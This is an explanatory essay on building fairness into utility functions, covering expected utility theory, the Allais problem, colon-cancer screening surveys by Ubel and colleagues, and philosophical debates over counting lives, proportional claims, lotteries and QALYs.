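# Encoding Fairness in Utility Functions, and What Maximising Expected Value Leaves Out

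## Expected utility and the choices it leaves to the modeller

A utility function is a formula that scores the outcomes of a decision. Encoding fairness in it means making the score depend on how benefits, or chances of benefits, are distributed across people, as well as on their total size. Utility functions come from decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. Health services and safety regulators apply the theory through decision models. The modeller lists the options, estimates what each could lead to and how likely each result is, scores every result, and picks the option with the highest score on average. A value that the modeller leaves out of the score cannot affect the recommendation, however much it matters to the people who rely on the model. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on what goes into the score, and decision theory settles little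 of that.

### Outcomes, probabilities and scores

An outcome is one way things could turn out, described in every respect that matters for judging it. Each outcome of an option has a probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is if someone takes that option. The expected value of a quantity is its probability-weighted average, found by multiplying each possible amount by its probability and adding the results. A lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of 10,000 ducats, although it never pays that sum.

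Expected utility is the same kind of average, taken over scores instead of ducats. Write U(o) for the score of outcome o, and P_A(o) for the probability of o if someone chooses option A. Then

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

and the rule is to choose the option with the highest EU. The utility function is U, the part that assigns the scores.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker would most like to stay dry with free hands, then to stay dry carrying the umbrella, and would least like to get wet. Here are two sets of scores that fit this order.

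| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring A: take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Scoring A: leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Scoring B: take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Scoring B: leave umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The walker should take the umbrella under scoring A and leave it at home under scoring B. The forecast and the order of preference are the same in both, and only the gaps between outcomes differ. Carrying the umbrella sits halfway between the worst and the best outcome in scoring A, and a third of the way up in scoring B. Ranking the outcomes is therefore not enough, because the modeller also needs a basis for the sizes of the gaps.

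### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a way to infer how much more a person values one option than another from their choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a person who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. This person can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until the two offers seem equally good to them. If that happens at a chance of three quarters, Bangkok scores 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If they would give up Bangkok for even a slim chance of Cardiff, Bangkok scores close to 0, which suggests they think it hardly better than Amsterdam.

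The method takes for granted that people value a lottery at the average of its prizes, which is close to assuming what needs proving. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on the preferences themselves:

- The person can compare any two gambles (completeness).
- The preferences do not run in a circle (transitivity).
- If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
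- If B is at least as good as A, it stays so when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing (independence).

They proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions can be represented as maximising the expected value of some function of the outcomes. The person need not calculate anything, because the function is a description of their preferences. Those preferences determine the function except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zeros and units to measure the same temperatures.

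Not everyone accepts the conditions. Many people feel that no chance of death, however small, is worth running for ten dollars. That would violate continuity, though the same people would cross a road, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence faces a more serious objection. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, people choose between 2,400 dollars for certain and a draw from a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay 2,500 dollars, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing in both options, the choice is between 34 tickets paying 2,400 dollars and 33 paying 2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. Since the 66 tickets pay the same under both options in each version, independence forbids the switch, and no utility function over the sums of money can reproduce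 both choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, expected utility is still the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but attitudes to risk are one of four areas where philosophers challenge it. The best-known objection from fairness also concerns independence.

For a modeller, though, the bigger limitation is that all four conditions constrain only how preferences fit together, not what they are for. McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, recalls Hume's remark that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Such a preference can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so can a preference for charity over lavish dinners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea that utility functions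 have to leave ethics out as a common misconception, and attributes it to the many economic models that assume selfish preferences. A modeller can even include the fact that an act involved a lie in the description of its outcomes, and give them lower scores as a result. The theorem neither requires a utility function to include fairness nor prevents it from doing so, though whether every kind of fairness can be included in this way is a harder question.

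### Three things called "utility"

This is hard to see partly because of the word "utility". A parent who would rather die than let their child die ranks the outcome in which the parent dies above the one in which the child does.

Which of the two outcomes has higher utility depends on what "utility" means. If it means the number that represents the parent's preferences, it is higher when the parent dies, because the parent prefers that outcome. If it means the parent's well-being, or how good the parent's life is for the parent, it is lower when the parent dies, assuming that a longer life, even a grieving one, would have been better for them. If it means the objective that a rescue service has coded into a planning model, such as the number of deaths avoided, the two outcomes tie, because one person dies in each.

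Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces the history of this confusion. For Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, utility was a property of objects, their tendency to produce benefit or happiness. Economists gradually shifted the word's meaning from the usefulness of a thing to the good it produces, so that a person's "utility" came to mean that person's own good. The technical sense, a number that represents preferences, came later and was added to the older one.

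Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, argues that confusing utility with well-being has led to mistakes. By construction, a person who fits the von Neumann–Morgenstern pattern is neutral about risk to utility: one unit for certain is as good as an even chance of two units or none. Anyone who reads "utility" as well-being will conclude that the same holds for well-being, which isn't obvious. If the goodness of a day were the number of hours spent on philosophy, an hour for certain might well be better than an even chance of two hours or none. The theorem allows this, because a person's utility may rise more and more slowly as well-being rises.

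Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that one could replace the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale with its square and describe exactly the same behaviour as maximising the expected value of the square root of the new number. The original scale is convenient for stating laws of choice, but that gives it no ethical standing. John Harsanyi disagreed, holding that the scale expresses how much importance people attach to their various needs. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi, but allows that Harsanyi's own theorem about adding up individual utilities supplies a better argument for the same view.

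Representing people's preferences is also not enough to decide how to divide goods among them. Two travellers may both score Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1, and so make the same choices, even though one would love Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so adding different people's scores makes no sense until someone has decided how the scales line up. Any model that sums benefits over a population contains such a decision, whether or not its makers noticed.

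### Counting lives is already a choice of values

Choosing to maximise the expected number of lives saved is an ethical judgement, even though it can look like a way of avoiding one. It means adopting a particular utility function, U(n) = n, which is linear and depends only on n, the number of lives saved.

The expected utility theorem does not determine whether utility should rise in a straight line with the number of people saved. Suppose one rescue plan saves 10 people for certain, and another has an even chance of saving 22 people or nobody. If utility equals the number saved, the gamble has the higher expected utility, at 11 against 10. If utility is the square root of the number saved, the certain plan does, at about 3.16 against 2.35. Both functions rank saving more lives above saving fewer, and both produce consistent preferences.

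The simplicity of a straight line does not by itself make it the right choice. McCarthy criticises the general habit of taking the simplest-looking function that fits a ranking and treating it as the measure of goodness. One old proposal, for example, counts every just noticeable step between outcomes as equally large. A wine connoisseur might risk a lot to taste the very best wine rather than the next best, and hardly care whether a rough house wine gets one grade better, yet the proposal gives the two improvements the same value. McCarthy calls the method "ethically entirely arbitrary".

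Equal steps are easier to defend for lives than for wines. There is a serious moral argument that each life matters as much as any other, so the eleventh life saved should add as much as the first. But someone could accept that argument and still prefer to save 10 lives for certain, just as someone might prefer the guaranteed hour of philosophy.

U(n) = n also contains only one quantity. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, gives a variant of the trolley problem that illustrates this. Five people have a 10% chance of surviving if nobody acts. Acting raises their chance to 50% but exposes a sixth person, who was in no danger, to a 40% chance of death. Expected deaths are 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 without action and 5 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.9 with it, so the rule favours acting, perhaps rightly. A different intervention might leave the sixth person alone and give the five a 42% chance of survival, in which case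 expected deaths are again 5 × 0.58 = 2.9. A modeller who counts only expected deaths has to treat the two interventions as equally good, although only the first puts a bystander at risk. Wei instead criticises people who reject such trade-offs, arguing that they struggle to state a sensible threshold for how much risk to the sixth person is too much.

Health economists often count quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, instead of lives. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or two years at half of full health. Changing the unit can reverse a recommendation. A programme that saves ten people who each go on to live five years in full health yields 50 QALYs, while one that saves four people who each live thirty years at 0.8 of full health yields 96. Counting QALYs therefore favours the second programme, even though it saves fewer lives. People disagree about whether someone with five years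 left has as strong a claim to rescue as someone with thirty, and the choice of unit settles that question before the model runs. A plain total of QALYs is also linear, since each QALY adds the same amount whoever receives it.

### Why a curved function of money is not yet fairness

Some common utility functions favour the poor, which is easily mistaken for a concern with fairness. The idea behind them goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for the lottery ticket described earlier, which gave an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper could not. The odds and the prizes are the same for both men, so the prizes must be worth different amounts to them. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of money. Each extra pound adds less benefit than the one before, so a pound does more good for a poor person than for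 a rich one, and a graph of benefit against wealth flattens as it rises.

This leaves out how well-being itself is distributed. A social welfare function is a rule that ranks distributions of well-being across people, and the simplest, the utilitarian one, ranks them by total well-being. Wei compares two distributions between two people, (5, 1) and (3, 3). If the figures are thousands of pounds and well-being is the square root of money, total well-being is about 3.24 in the unequal case and 3.46 in the equal one, so a utilitarian prefers the even split. If the figures are instead levels of well-being, both totals are 6 and the utilitarian is indifferent, even though in the first distribution one person's life is going five times as well as the other's. The square-root curve favours spreading money evenly because that produces more total well-being, but it gives no reason to spread well-being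 evenly.

The two can even conflict. A poor person's chronic illness may leave little that money can improve, so that an extra pound adds half as much to their well-being as to a rich, healthy person's. A utilitarian with a fixed sum to hand out would then give the pound to the rich person, who was already better off.

To give weight to the distribution itself, a modeller could apply a concave function again, this time to well-being. Broome gives the sum of the square roots of people's well-being as an example of a formula on which equality has value. It belongs to the prioritarian family, in which a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Applied to well-being levels of (5, 1) and (3, 3), it yields 3.24 and 3.46, the same results as the same formula gave for money. Someone reading the code would therefore need to know what the inputs measure to tell whether the modeller valued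 equality or only wanted the money to produce as much well-being as possible.

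## Maximising lives saved: the screening example

The two interventions in Wei's trolley case tied on expected deaths, so preferring the fairer one did not increase expected deaths. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) posed a harder choice, asking people whether they would accept fewer lives saved in total so that everyone could share in the benefit.

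### Two tests on one budget

In their scenario, a government has a fixed budget for screening people at low risk of colon cancer. It can buy a cheap test that misses some early-stage cancers, or a more expensive one that catches more of them. The budget covers either the cheap test for everyone, which would prevent 1,000 deaths, or the better test for half the population, which would prevent 1,100. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares programmes by their health benefit for the money spent, so it ranks the better test higher because it saves 100 more lives at the same cost.

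Many participants rejected that answer and chose the cheaper test: 56% of prospective jurors, 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision making. Most of them cited equity. A smaller number thought that offering a test to only half the population was politically unworkable, or that 100 extra lives was too small a gain to justify it.

The experts' 41% is perhaps the most striking figure, because they often carry out cost-effectiveness analyses themselves and presumably followed the arithmetic. The jurors' 56% is harder to interpret. Someone who expects a political row is not making a claim about fairness, and someone who finds 100 lives too small a gain might have switched at 300. The question also offered only one trade-off, so the answers don't show how many lives people would give up before changing their minds.

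In *Attitudes on cost-effectiveness and equity*, Li, Wong and colleagues put the same scenario to 881 medical students and doctors in the Boston area. They found that 36% of the students, 44% of the doctors in training and 53% of the practising physicians chose the cheaper test. By contrast, people who discussed choices between bowel-cancer programmes for *Understanding the Preferences and Considerations of the Public Towards Risk‐Stratified Screening* typically looked first at the number of deaths prevented.

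### The chances each person gets

Suppose the population is a million people, all at the same risk. The table gives each person's chance of being saved, meaning the chance that screening prevents their death from colon cancer.

| Programme | First half | Second half | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper test for everyone | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Better test for a fixed half | 0.0022 | 0 | 1,100 |
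| Better test for a half drawn by lot, before the draw | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 1,100 |

A lottery for the better test answers the obvious complaint that half the population gets no chance of being saved by it. If the government draws the half at random, each person has a 0.5 chance of getting the test and, if tested, a 0.0022 chance of being saved by it. Everyone therefore has the same overall chance of being saved, 0.5 × 0.0022 = 0.0011, which is 10% higher than under the cheaper test. Anyone who still prefers the cheaper test must object to something other than unequal chances before the draw.

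So it matters whether the participants had a lottery in mind. Ubel, in *Outside the operating room*, a later account of the survey, describes the half as "selected randomly", and the philosopher Luc Bovens reads the study the same way. But in the 1996 wording that Li and colleagues reproduce, half of the people can receive the test and half cannot, and nothing specifies who chooses them or how. Some of the Boston respondents asked how anyone could choose the half fairly. A juror in 1996 might have pictured a lottery, or the better test going to the suburbs with the best hospitals. Some of the 56% might have been content with a fair draw, but we cannot tell from the survey how many.

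### Before and after the draw

In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens describes a similar case involving a drug. Without treatment, 70% of people survive. A cheap drug for everyone raises that to 80%. An expensive drug raises it to slightly over 90%, but the budget covers only half the population, say the half living in cities and not the half in the countryside. Average survival is then slightly over 80%, so maximising the expected number of survivors means buying the expensive drug.

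Someone who also dislikes a spread in people's chances might not choose the expensive drug. One way to express that dislike is to take the square root of each person's chance before averaging. Broome applied the same curve to well-being, and Bovens uses a family of formulas that includes it. If the expensive drug gives city-dwellers a 90.5% chance, its average root is about 0.8940, slightly below the cheap drug's 0.8944, so the cheap drug is preferred.

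A small change would reverse this result. If the expensive drug had the same 10% advantage in lives saved as the better cancer test, it would raise survival to 92% and the average root would be 0.8979, which favours the expensive drug.

In the screening case, the curve has even less effect on people's chances of escaping death from colon cancer. If the cancer would otherwise kill 3,000 of the million, everyone's chance of escaping death from it is 99.80% with the cheaper test. With the better test, it is 99.92% for one half and 99.70% for the other. Only an extraordinarily steep curve would make so small a gap outweigh the 100 extra lives the better test saves. But suppose the modeller instead takes the square root of each person's chance of *being saved*. With the better test, that chance is 0.0022 for one half and zero for the other, which gives an average score of 0.0235. The cheaper test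 scores much higher, at 0.0316. Both methods describe the same facts, so a modeller who wanted to respect the jurors' answer would have to decide which chance to score.

Bovens's city-dwellers never entered a draw. When there is a draw, a decision theorist can argue that the restricted programme is the only reasonable choice, because beforehand it gives everyone the same chance and a better one than the alternative. Bovens imagines the other side asking why people's chances before the draw should be the ones that count. Perhaps everyone would have agreed to the draw, but nobody asked them, and it is doubtful whether hypothetical consent can justify anything. Bovens concludes that it is not irrational to judge by people's prospects after the draw, when half of them have a worse one. The general dispute is between ex ante fairness, which concerns the chances people have beforehand, and ex post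 fairness, which concerns what they end up with.

But the decision theorist can also reply that, on the same figures, 1,900 people will have died under the better test and 2,000 under the cheaper one once the cancer has run its course. The better test looks worse only between the draw and the illness. That period may still matter, because it is when a government tells half its citizens that it will not test them. The complaint is then about how the government treats people, which a formula based only on survival leaves out.

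Bovens also discusses an objection, adapted from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz, to caring about the spread of chances at all. A hundred farmers are about to plough a field that contains a bomb, and exactly one of them will set it off and die. An expert can detonate it safely but will catch pneumonia doing so. If full health is worth 1, pneumonia 0.9 and death 0, then keeping the expert at home gives each farmer an expected value of 0.99 and the expert 1. Sending the expert gives each farmer 1 and the expert 0.9. Someone with a strong enough aversion to unequal expectations would keep the expert at home and let a farmer die, which seems plainly wrong.

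Bovens replies that the example is persuasive in large part because of its special features: pneumonia is far less bad than death, someone is certain to die, and the question is what the expert should do rather than what a policymaker should impose on others. Suppose instead that a policymaker had to order the expert to lose a limb, and that the farmers faced independent risks, so possibly none would die. Bovens thinks we would then be much less comfortable with simply adding up the expected harms. That seems right, though it defends only a moderate concern for unequal chances.

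### Support for equity when coverage is incomplete

A lottery can equalise the chances, but a follow-up suggests that many of the people who chose the cheaper test were trying to protect complete coverage. *Are preferences for equity over efficiency in health care allocation* (Ubel, 2000) reports on a survey of physicians and prospective jurors about screening for people on Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Each respondent received one of three versions at random. In every version, the cheaper test saved 1,000 lives and the better one saved 1,100, and only the coverage varied.

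| Share the cheaper test could reach | Share the better test could reach | Physicians choosing the cheaper test | Jurors choosing the cheaper test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 59% | 56% |
| 90% | 40% | 38% | 28% |
| 50% | 25% | 26% | 27% |

In the middle row, the cheaper test's coverage still exceeds the better test's by half the population, and it now reaches more than twice as many people, up from twice as many. People who wanted the benefit spread widely should have liked the cheaper test at least as much as before, but support for it among the jurors halved.

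Smooth formulas do not behave like this. If we add up the square roots of everyone's chance of being saved, the cheaper test scores 35% higher than the better one in the first and last versions, and 43% higher in the middle version. A modeller using that formula would therefore recommend the cheaper test most firmly in the middle version, where only 28% of jurors wanted it.

A sensible principle would produce this pattern. When a programme covers everyone, nobody has to choose the recipients or turn people away. At 90% coverage someone has to do both, so the cheaper test no longer has that advantage and people may as well save the extra 100 lives.

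A third study makes it harder to believe that respondents were following that principle. Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001), in *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, gave people several scenarios each and varied the order. In Ubel's later account, one group started with the original choice, and 60% picked the cheaper test. The researchers then told them that the number of people on Medicaid had doubled, so the cheaper test could reach only 50% of them and the more expensive test only 25%. Almost nobody switched, and 60% still wanted the cheaper test. Only about a quarter of people had chosen it at those levels of coverage when they weren't given the original choice first.

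Ubel calls such preferences "often disturbingly arbitrary" and concludes that cost-effectiveness is the most rational and ethical way to set limits. That conclusion seems too quick. The same change of order moved support for the *better* test from nearly three quarters down to 40%, so the wish to save the most lives was just as fragile as the wish for equity. Perhaps people stuck to an answer they had given a minute earlier. The instability is a good reason not to derive a fairness weight from a single survey question, but it doesn't show which answer was right.

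### Six hundred people against five hundred

The case for saving the most lives does not depend on surveys. Each life matters equally. A claim here is a reason, owed to a particular person, why that person should get a good. People whom only the better test would save have claims too, even though nobody can yet name them. Choosing the cheaper test lets some of these people die for the sake of equal access, and they could fairly object that equal access did not help them.

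The usual figure of 100 more lives saved is a net figure. Suppose the better test catches every cancer the cheaper one does and others too, and that the cheaper test, given to everyone, would save 500 people in each half of the population. In the half that gets the better test, 1,100 people are saved, 600 more than the cheaper test would have saved. In the other half, 500 people die whom the cheaper test would have saved, which leaves a net gain of 100.

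This helps both sides. Defenders of the better test can point to 600 people with a claim to it, not merely 100, while defenders of the cheaper test can reply that saving those 600 means that 500 others die, each of whom loses just as much. The case for the better test then rests on the idea that 600 deaths are worse than 500.

### Whether the numbers should count

John Taurek denied this idea in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), a paper that philosophers still argue about. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think it obvious that the five should have it. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance of living.

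Taurek argues that if the one person owned the drug, it would be permissible for them to take it and survive. He asks how a stranger could then be bound to give it to the five, if the facts that make their deaths worse are the same for everybody. He also argues that the greater number of deaths is not a greater loss for any person, because each of the six stands to lose only one life.

Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that people may give their own survival extra weight, but that a stranger choosing between other people has no such permission. This seems to answer the first argument. The second is harder to answer, because nobody experiences the sum. But an outcome can be worse even if no single person bears all of it. Two people in agony is worse than one, although neither feels double the pain.

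T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), tried to defend saving the larger number without adding lives together. If a rescuer can save only one of two strangers, their claims balance. If another stranger joins one side, a rescuer who still treats the choice as a tie acts as though the newcomer were not there. A follower of Taurek can answer that the coin toss gives the newcomer a half chance of rescue. This reply has some force, but the rescuer would have tossed the same coin at the same odds without the newcomer.

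Taurek allowed that public rescue services may have a policy of saving the larger number if everyone who shares the resource could have accepted the policy in advance because it improved their own chances. A screening budget with a lottery comes close to meeting that condition, since it raises each person's chance of being saved from 0.001 to 0.0011. The condition fails when the half to be screened is fixed beforehand, as with Bovens's city-dwellers, because the people in the countryside would have had no reason to agree.

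Even people who think numbers matter can disagree about whether saving the larger group is *fair* or merely better. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, Kamm considers a budget that can cure either six people of one fatal disease or five people of another, the same ratio as 600 to 500. Some think fairness requires giving each group a chance in proportion to its size and need, so the six would get a 6/11 chance and the five a 5/11 chance. If a government applied this to the two screening programmes, it would have about a 55% chance of choosing the better test, and the expected number of lives saved would fall from 1,100 to about 1,055.

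Others hold that fairness itself requires counting. On this view, the claim of each person in the smaller group balances an equal claim in the larger group, which then gets the resource because it has claims left over. This procedure gives equal weight to the claims of the five people in the smaller group. If that is right, a modeller who counts lives in such a case has not sacrificed fairness for a better total.

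Kamm uses the case of a sore throat to test the idea that people's chances of getting a scarce drug should match the strength of their needs. On this idea, someone who wants the drug for a sore throat should get a small chance of it, and if that person wins, somebody else dies. Kamm doubts that fairness demands this chance and is overridden to prevent the death, because we do not override fairness so readily elsewhere. Suppose a doctor and a janitor both need the last dose of a medicine, and the doctor, if cured, would save one more person. Kamm thinks the extra life may not be reason enough to deny the janitor an equal chance. So fairness probably does not require giving the person with the sore throat any chance of the drug.

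The argument works well against lottery tickets for trivial needs. It is weaker against a proportional lottery among people who all face death, as in the screening case. The example of the doctor and the janitor is also a problem for simply counting lives, because a rule that maximises lives saved gives the dose to the doctor.

Some people distrust adding up benefits across people and would rather compare individuals in pairs, a method Kamm also describes. If the half of the population that would get the better test is fixed in advance, a person in that half loses a 0.0012 chance of being saved if the government buys the cheaper test, and a person in the other half loses a 0.001 chance if it buys the better one. The first loss is larger, so pairwise comparison also favours the better test, though narrowly. Giving priority to whoever would be left worse off could reverse that result, because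 a person with no test has the poorest prospect.

Kamm finds that even if fairness permits counting lives, cost-effectiveness analysis may leave out a reason to give patients equal chances. When two groups are the same size and equally ill, the benefit per dollar is the same whichever group is treated, so supporters of the analysis should see no reason to toss a coin. A utility function that counts only lives likewise gives the same score to a fair coin toss and an official's whim. But the patients care which of them survive, and Kamm argues that this is why fairness can sometimes require equal chances.

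## Naming the fairness concern

Most of the people who chose the cheaper cancer test gave equity as their reason. A modeller cannot turn that answer into a formula, because equity, like fairness, covers several demands that need different data and mathematics, and some of them conflict. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that when a treatment works better in one group than in another, nobody can equalise both the rate of treatment and the results. Suppose a treatment cures 80% of patients in one group and 40% in another of the same size, and there is only enough of it to treat half of all patients. Treating half of each group cures 40% of the first and 20% of the second. Curing the same share of both would mean treating a third of the first group and two thirds of the second, which cures about 27% of each.

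The pairs below help identify which demands a person accepts. The two options in each row are the same in every respect not mentioned. Anyone who sees a reason to prefer one of them has the corresponding concern, even if they think something else outweighs it.

| Concern | Test pair | What the model must record |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in proportion to strength | A debtor owes one friend £20 and another £60, and has £40 left. Pay them £10 and £30, or £20 each? | What each person has a claim to, how strong the claim is, and what they get |
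| Priority to the worse off | Relieve the same amount of pain in a moderately ill patient or a severely ill one? | How well off each person is without the benefit |
| Equality between people | Two people have well-being levels of 5 and 3. Leave them alone, or lower the 5 to 3 and help nobody? | Everyone's level, including people whom the decision does not affect |
| Equality between groups | Cure 100 people in one town, or 50 in each of two similar towns? | Which group each person belongs to |
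| Urgency | Give ten extra years to a patient who would otherwise die next week, or to one who would otherwise die in three months? | When the harm would come, and how likely it is |
| Desert or responsibility | Give a liver to a patient whose drinking damaged their own, or to one with an inherited disease? | How each person came to need help, and how much control they had |
| Non-discrimination | A patient gets a heart by winning a fair coin toss, or because an official prefers their ethnic group? | The grounds for the decision, as well as its result |

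### Broome's theory of claims

Broome's theory of fairness holds that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. The debtor's friends have equally strong claims, since the debtor promised to repay both, but the claims differ in amount. Paying £10 and £30 satisfies half of each. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, contrast this example with a joint project worth £20, on which one partner worked one day a week and the other three. Both partners have a claim to the same £20, but one claim is three times as strong, so they should get £5 and £15. The split is one to three in both cases, but for different reasons, so a modeller needs to record the amount and strength of each claim separately.

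A reason for giving someone a good is a claim only if it is owed to that person. In Kamm's example, a doctor and a janitor both need the last dose of a medicine, and the doctor would go on to save someone else. Saving that extra life is a reason to treat the doctor, but it is not owed to the doctor, so it does not make the doctor's claim stronger than the janitor's. The patient whom the doctor would save may also have a claim, but to the doctor's help rather than to the medicine. On Broome's theory, fairness requires treating the doctor and the janitor equally, and the extra life counts separately, as a benefit to weigh against fairness. Needs do not always create claims either. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller gives the example of needing an onion to cook dinner, which puts hardly anyone under a duty to provide one.

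If fairness took in all reasons, the fair choice would be the one with the most reasons behind it, and people on the losing side would get nothing. Broome thinks weighing claims against each other like this fails to respect the separateness of people. On his theory, fairness concerns how people fare compared with each other, not how well any one of them does. If one heart could go to either of two patients with equal claims, the only perfectly fair choice is to give it to neither. Broome accepts this because morality includes a duty to satisfy claims as well as fairness, so a doctor should save one of the patients even though doing so is somewhat unfair.

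A lottery reduces that unfairness. One patient still dies, but the doctor has treated the two equally in one respect, by giving them the same chance. Expected utility theory has trouble representing a preference for the lottery. Piller adds that a lottery is not always fair enough. A child may prefer no family outing to a lottery that a sibling might win, and Broome's theory gives that preference some support.

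### Objections to proportional claims

The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines a medicine that could save either one person's life or another person's little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim gives the second person about one chance in a thousand. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving that person no chance, much as Kamm did in the sore throat case.

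Piller replies that a weighted lottery can be fair as a procedure and still risk an unfair result, so we have to compare the two kinds of unfairness. Suppose two workers finish a job early and one of them can go home. If they did 51% and 49% of the work, giving the second worker no chance overrides a claim almost as strong as the first, while the worst a lottery could do is reward someone who did slightly less. If they did 90% and 10%, a lottery might send home the person who did a ninth as much as the other. Piller would hold a lottery only in the first case. This makes Broome's theory more plausible but less definite, because it leaves open how unequal the claims must be before a lottery becomes the less fair choice. Anyone writing a formula would have to pick that point. Hooker's alternative is awkward too, because it gives the worker who did 49% no chance.

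Hooker also objects that, on Broome's account, a debtor who burns the money has treated the creditors fairly, because they have all been treated alike. In Piller's version, a lecturer marks every essay by rolling dice. Piller thinks we can call this unjust without calling it unfair. If the lecturer marked just one essay properly and gave it a low mark, its author could complain that it wasn't marked by dice like the others, and we need a word for that complaint.

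Wintein and Heilmann instead make the satisfaction of claims part of fairness. Their rule is to satisfy claims such as debts as fully as possible first, and then to satisfy them proportionally. Under that rule it is unfair to pay out only £5 and £15 of the £40, whereas for Broome this is as fair as paying £10 and £30. Both views often recommend the same action to the debtor, because Broome also wants claims satisfied, for reasons other than fairness. The difference matters to a modeller who writes a separate term for fairness, because a term based on Broome's principle alone would rate an option that helps nobody as perfectly fair.

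James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that it is almost impossible to calculate how strong claims are, for instance when one patient may lose an arm and another a finger. Piller answers that some cases are easy, such as nine hours of work against one, and that others may have no exact answer. For the patient who may lose an arm, Piller suggests a chance from about 75% to 98%. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it would let a modeller treat the arm as anything from three to forty-nine times as important as the finger.

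### The worse off and the unequal

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that we favour the worse off out of compassion for people in dire straits, which we mistake for a demand of fairness, and that this compassion sometimes stops us from reasonably maximising health. Kamm replies, in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness*, with a case about twenty-year-olds, some of whom will die at 50 and others at 65. She argues that it might be right to fund research that gives the first group five more years instead of research that gives the second group seven, although nobody feels more compassion for the first group, since their deaths are thirty years away.

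The example is persuasive. In practice, it means that only a model that records whole lives would count one group as worse off, because the two groups may be equally healthy at twenty.

Kamm doesn't think the worst off should always come first. A blind person with arthritis may be worse off than a sighted person who is about to become nearly blind. But if we can't both treat the arthritis and prevent the near-blindness, it seems right to prevent the near-blindness, because it is more disabling.

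Equality is easy to confuse with priority because both favour well-being levels of (3, 3) over (5, 1). The test pair in the table separates them by making one person worse off and nobody better off. Someone who values equality for its own sake sees a reason to do that, though probably one that the loss outweighs, while someone who holds only the priority view sees none. The two views also lead to different formulas.

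Equality between groups is separate from equality between individuals. Manski observes that every race could face the same range of opportunities while individuals within each race face extremely unequal ones. In the example of the two towns, a formula based only on individuals gives the options the same value, since 100 people recover either way.

### Responsibility and discrimination

Bunnik (2023) reports in *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* that surveys consistently find the public wants to hold patients' "own fault" against them when hospitals allocate organs. Bunnik rejects this, arguing that addiction is a chronic illness with causes largely beyond the patient's control, and that excluding people for unhealthy behaviour conflicts with their equal moral worth. The argument from addiction is convincing, but it does not cover someone who turned down a vaccine, which the public would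 also count as the patient's own fault. The better objection in that case may be practical, because a hospital would have to find out what each patient understood and could have done differently, and medical records are unlikely to contain that.

Non-discrimination means that traits such as sex, ethnicity and social class should play no part in who gets an organ. Bunnik calls this a guardrail, meaning a limit on the allocation rule that can't be traded off against other goals. Deleting ethnicity from the inputs is not enough to show that a rule respects this limit. Bunnik notes that doctors are less likely to refer Black patients for transplant evaluation, so waiting list data leave out some of the people with the most reason to complain.

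### Disability and the QALY

Counting QALYs raises a harder question about discrimination. Suppose people would be equally content with five years without a disability or ten years with quadriplegia. A year with quadriplegia then counts as half a QALY. If only one of two people can be saved, and each would live ten more years, saving the one with quadriplegia yields 5 QALYs and saving the one without a disability yields 10. Maximising QALYs therefore means letting the disabled person die. The objection is that this person loses out because of a condition unrelated to the illness threatening their life. Broome (1994), in *Fairness versus doing the most good*, discusses the treatment of disabilities in Oregon's rationing plan as an example of the wider conflict.

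The philosopher Peter Singer accepts the result, other things being equal. He thinks the only alternative is to deny that disability makes a life less good in terms of health, which would leave no reason to spend money on curing or preventing it.

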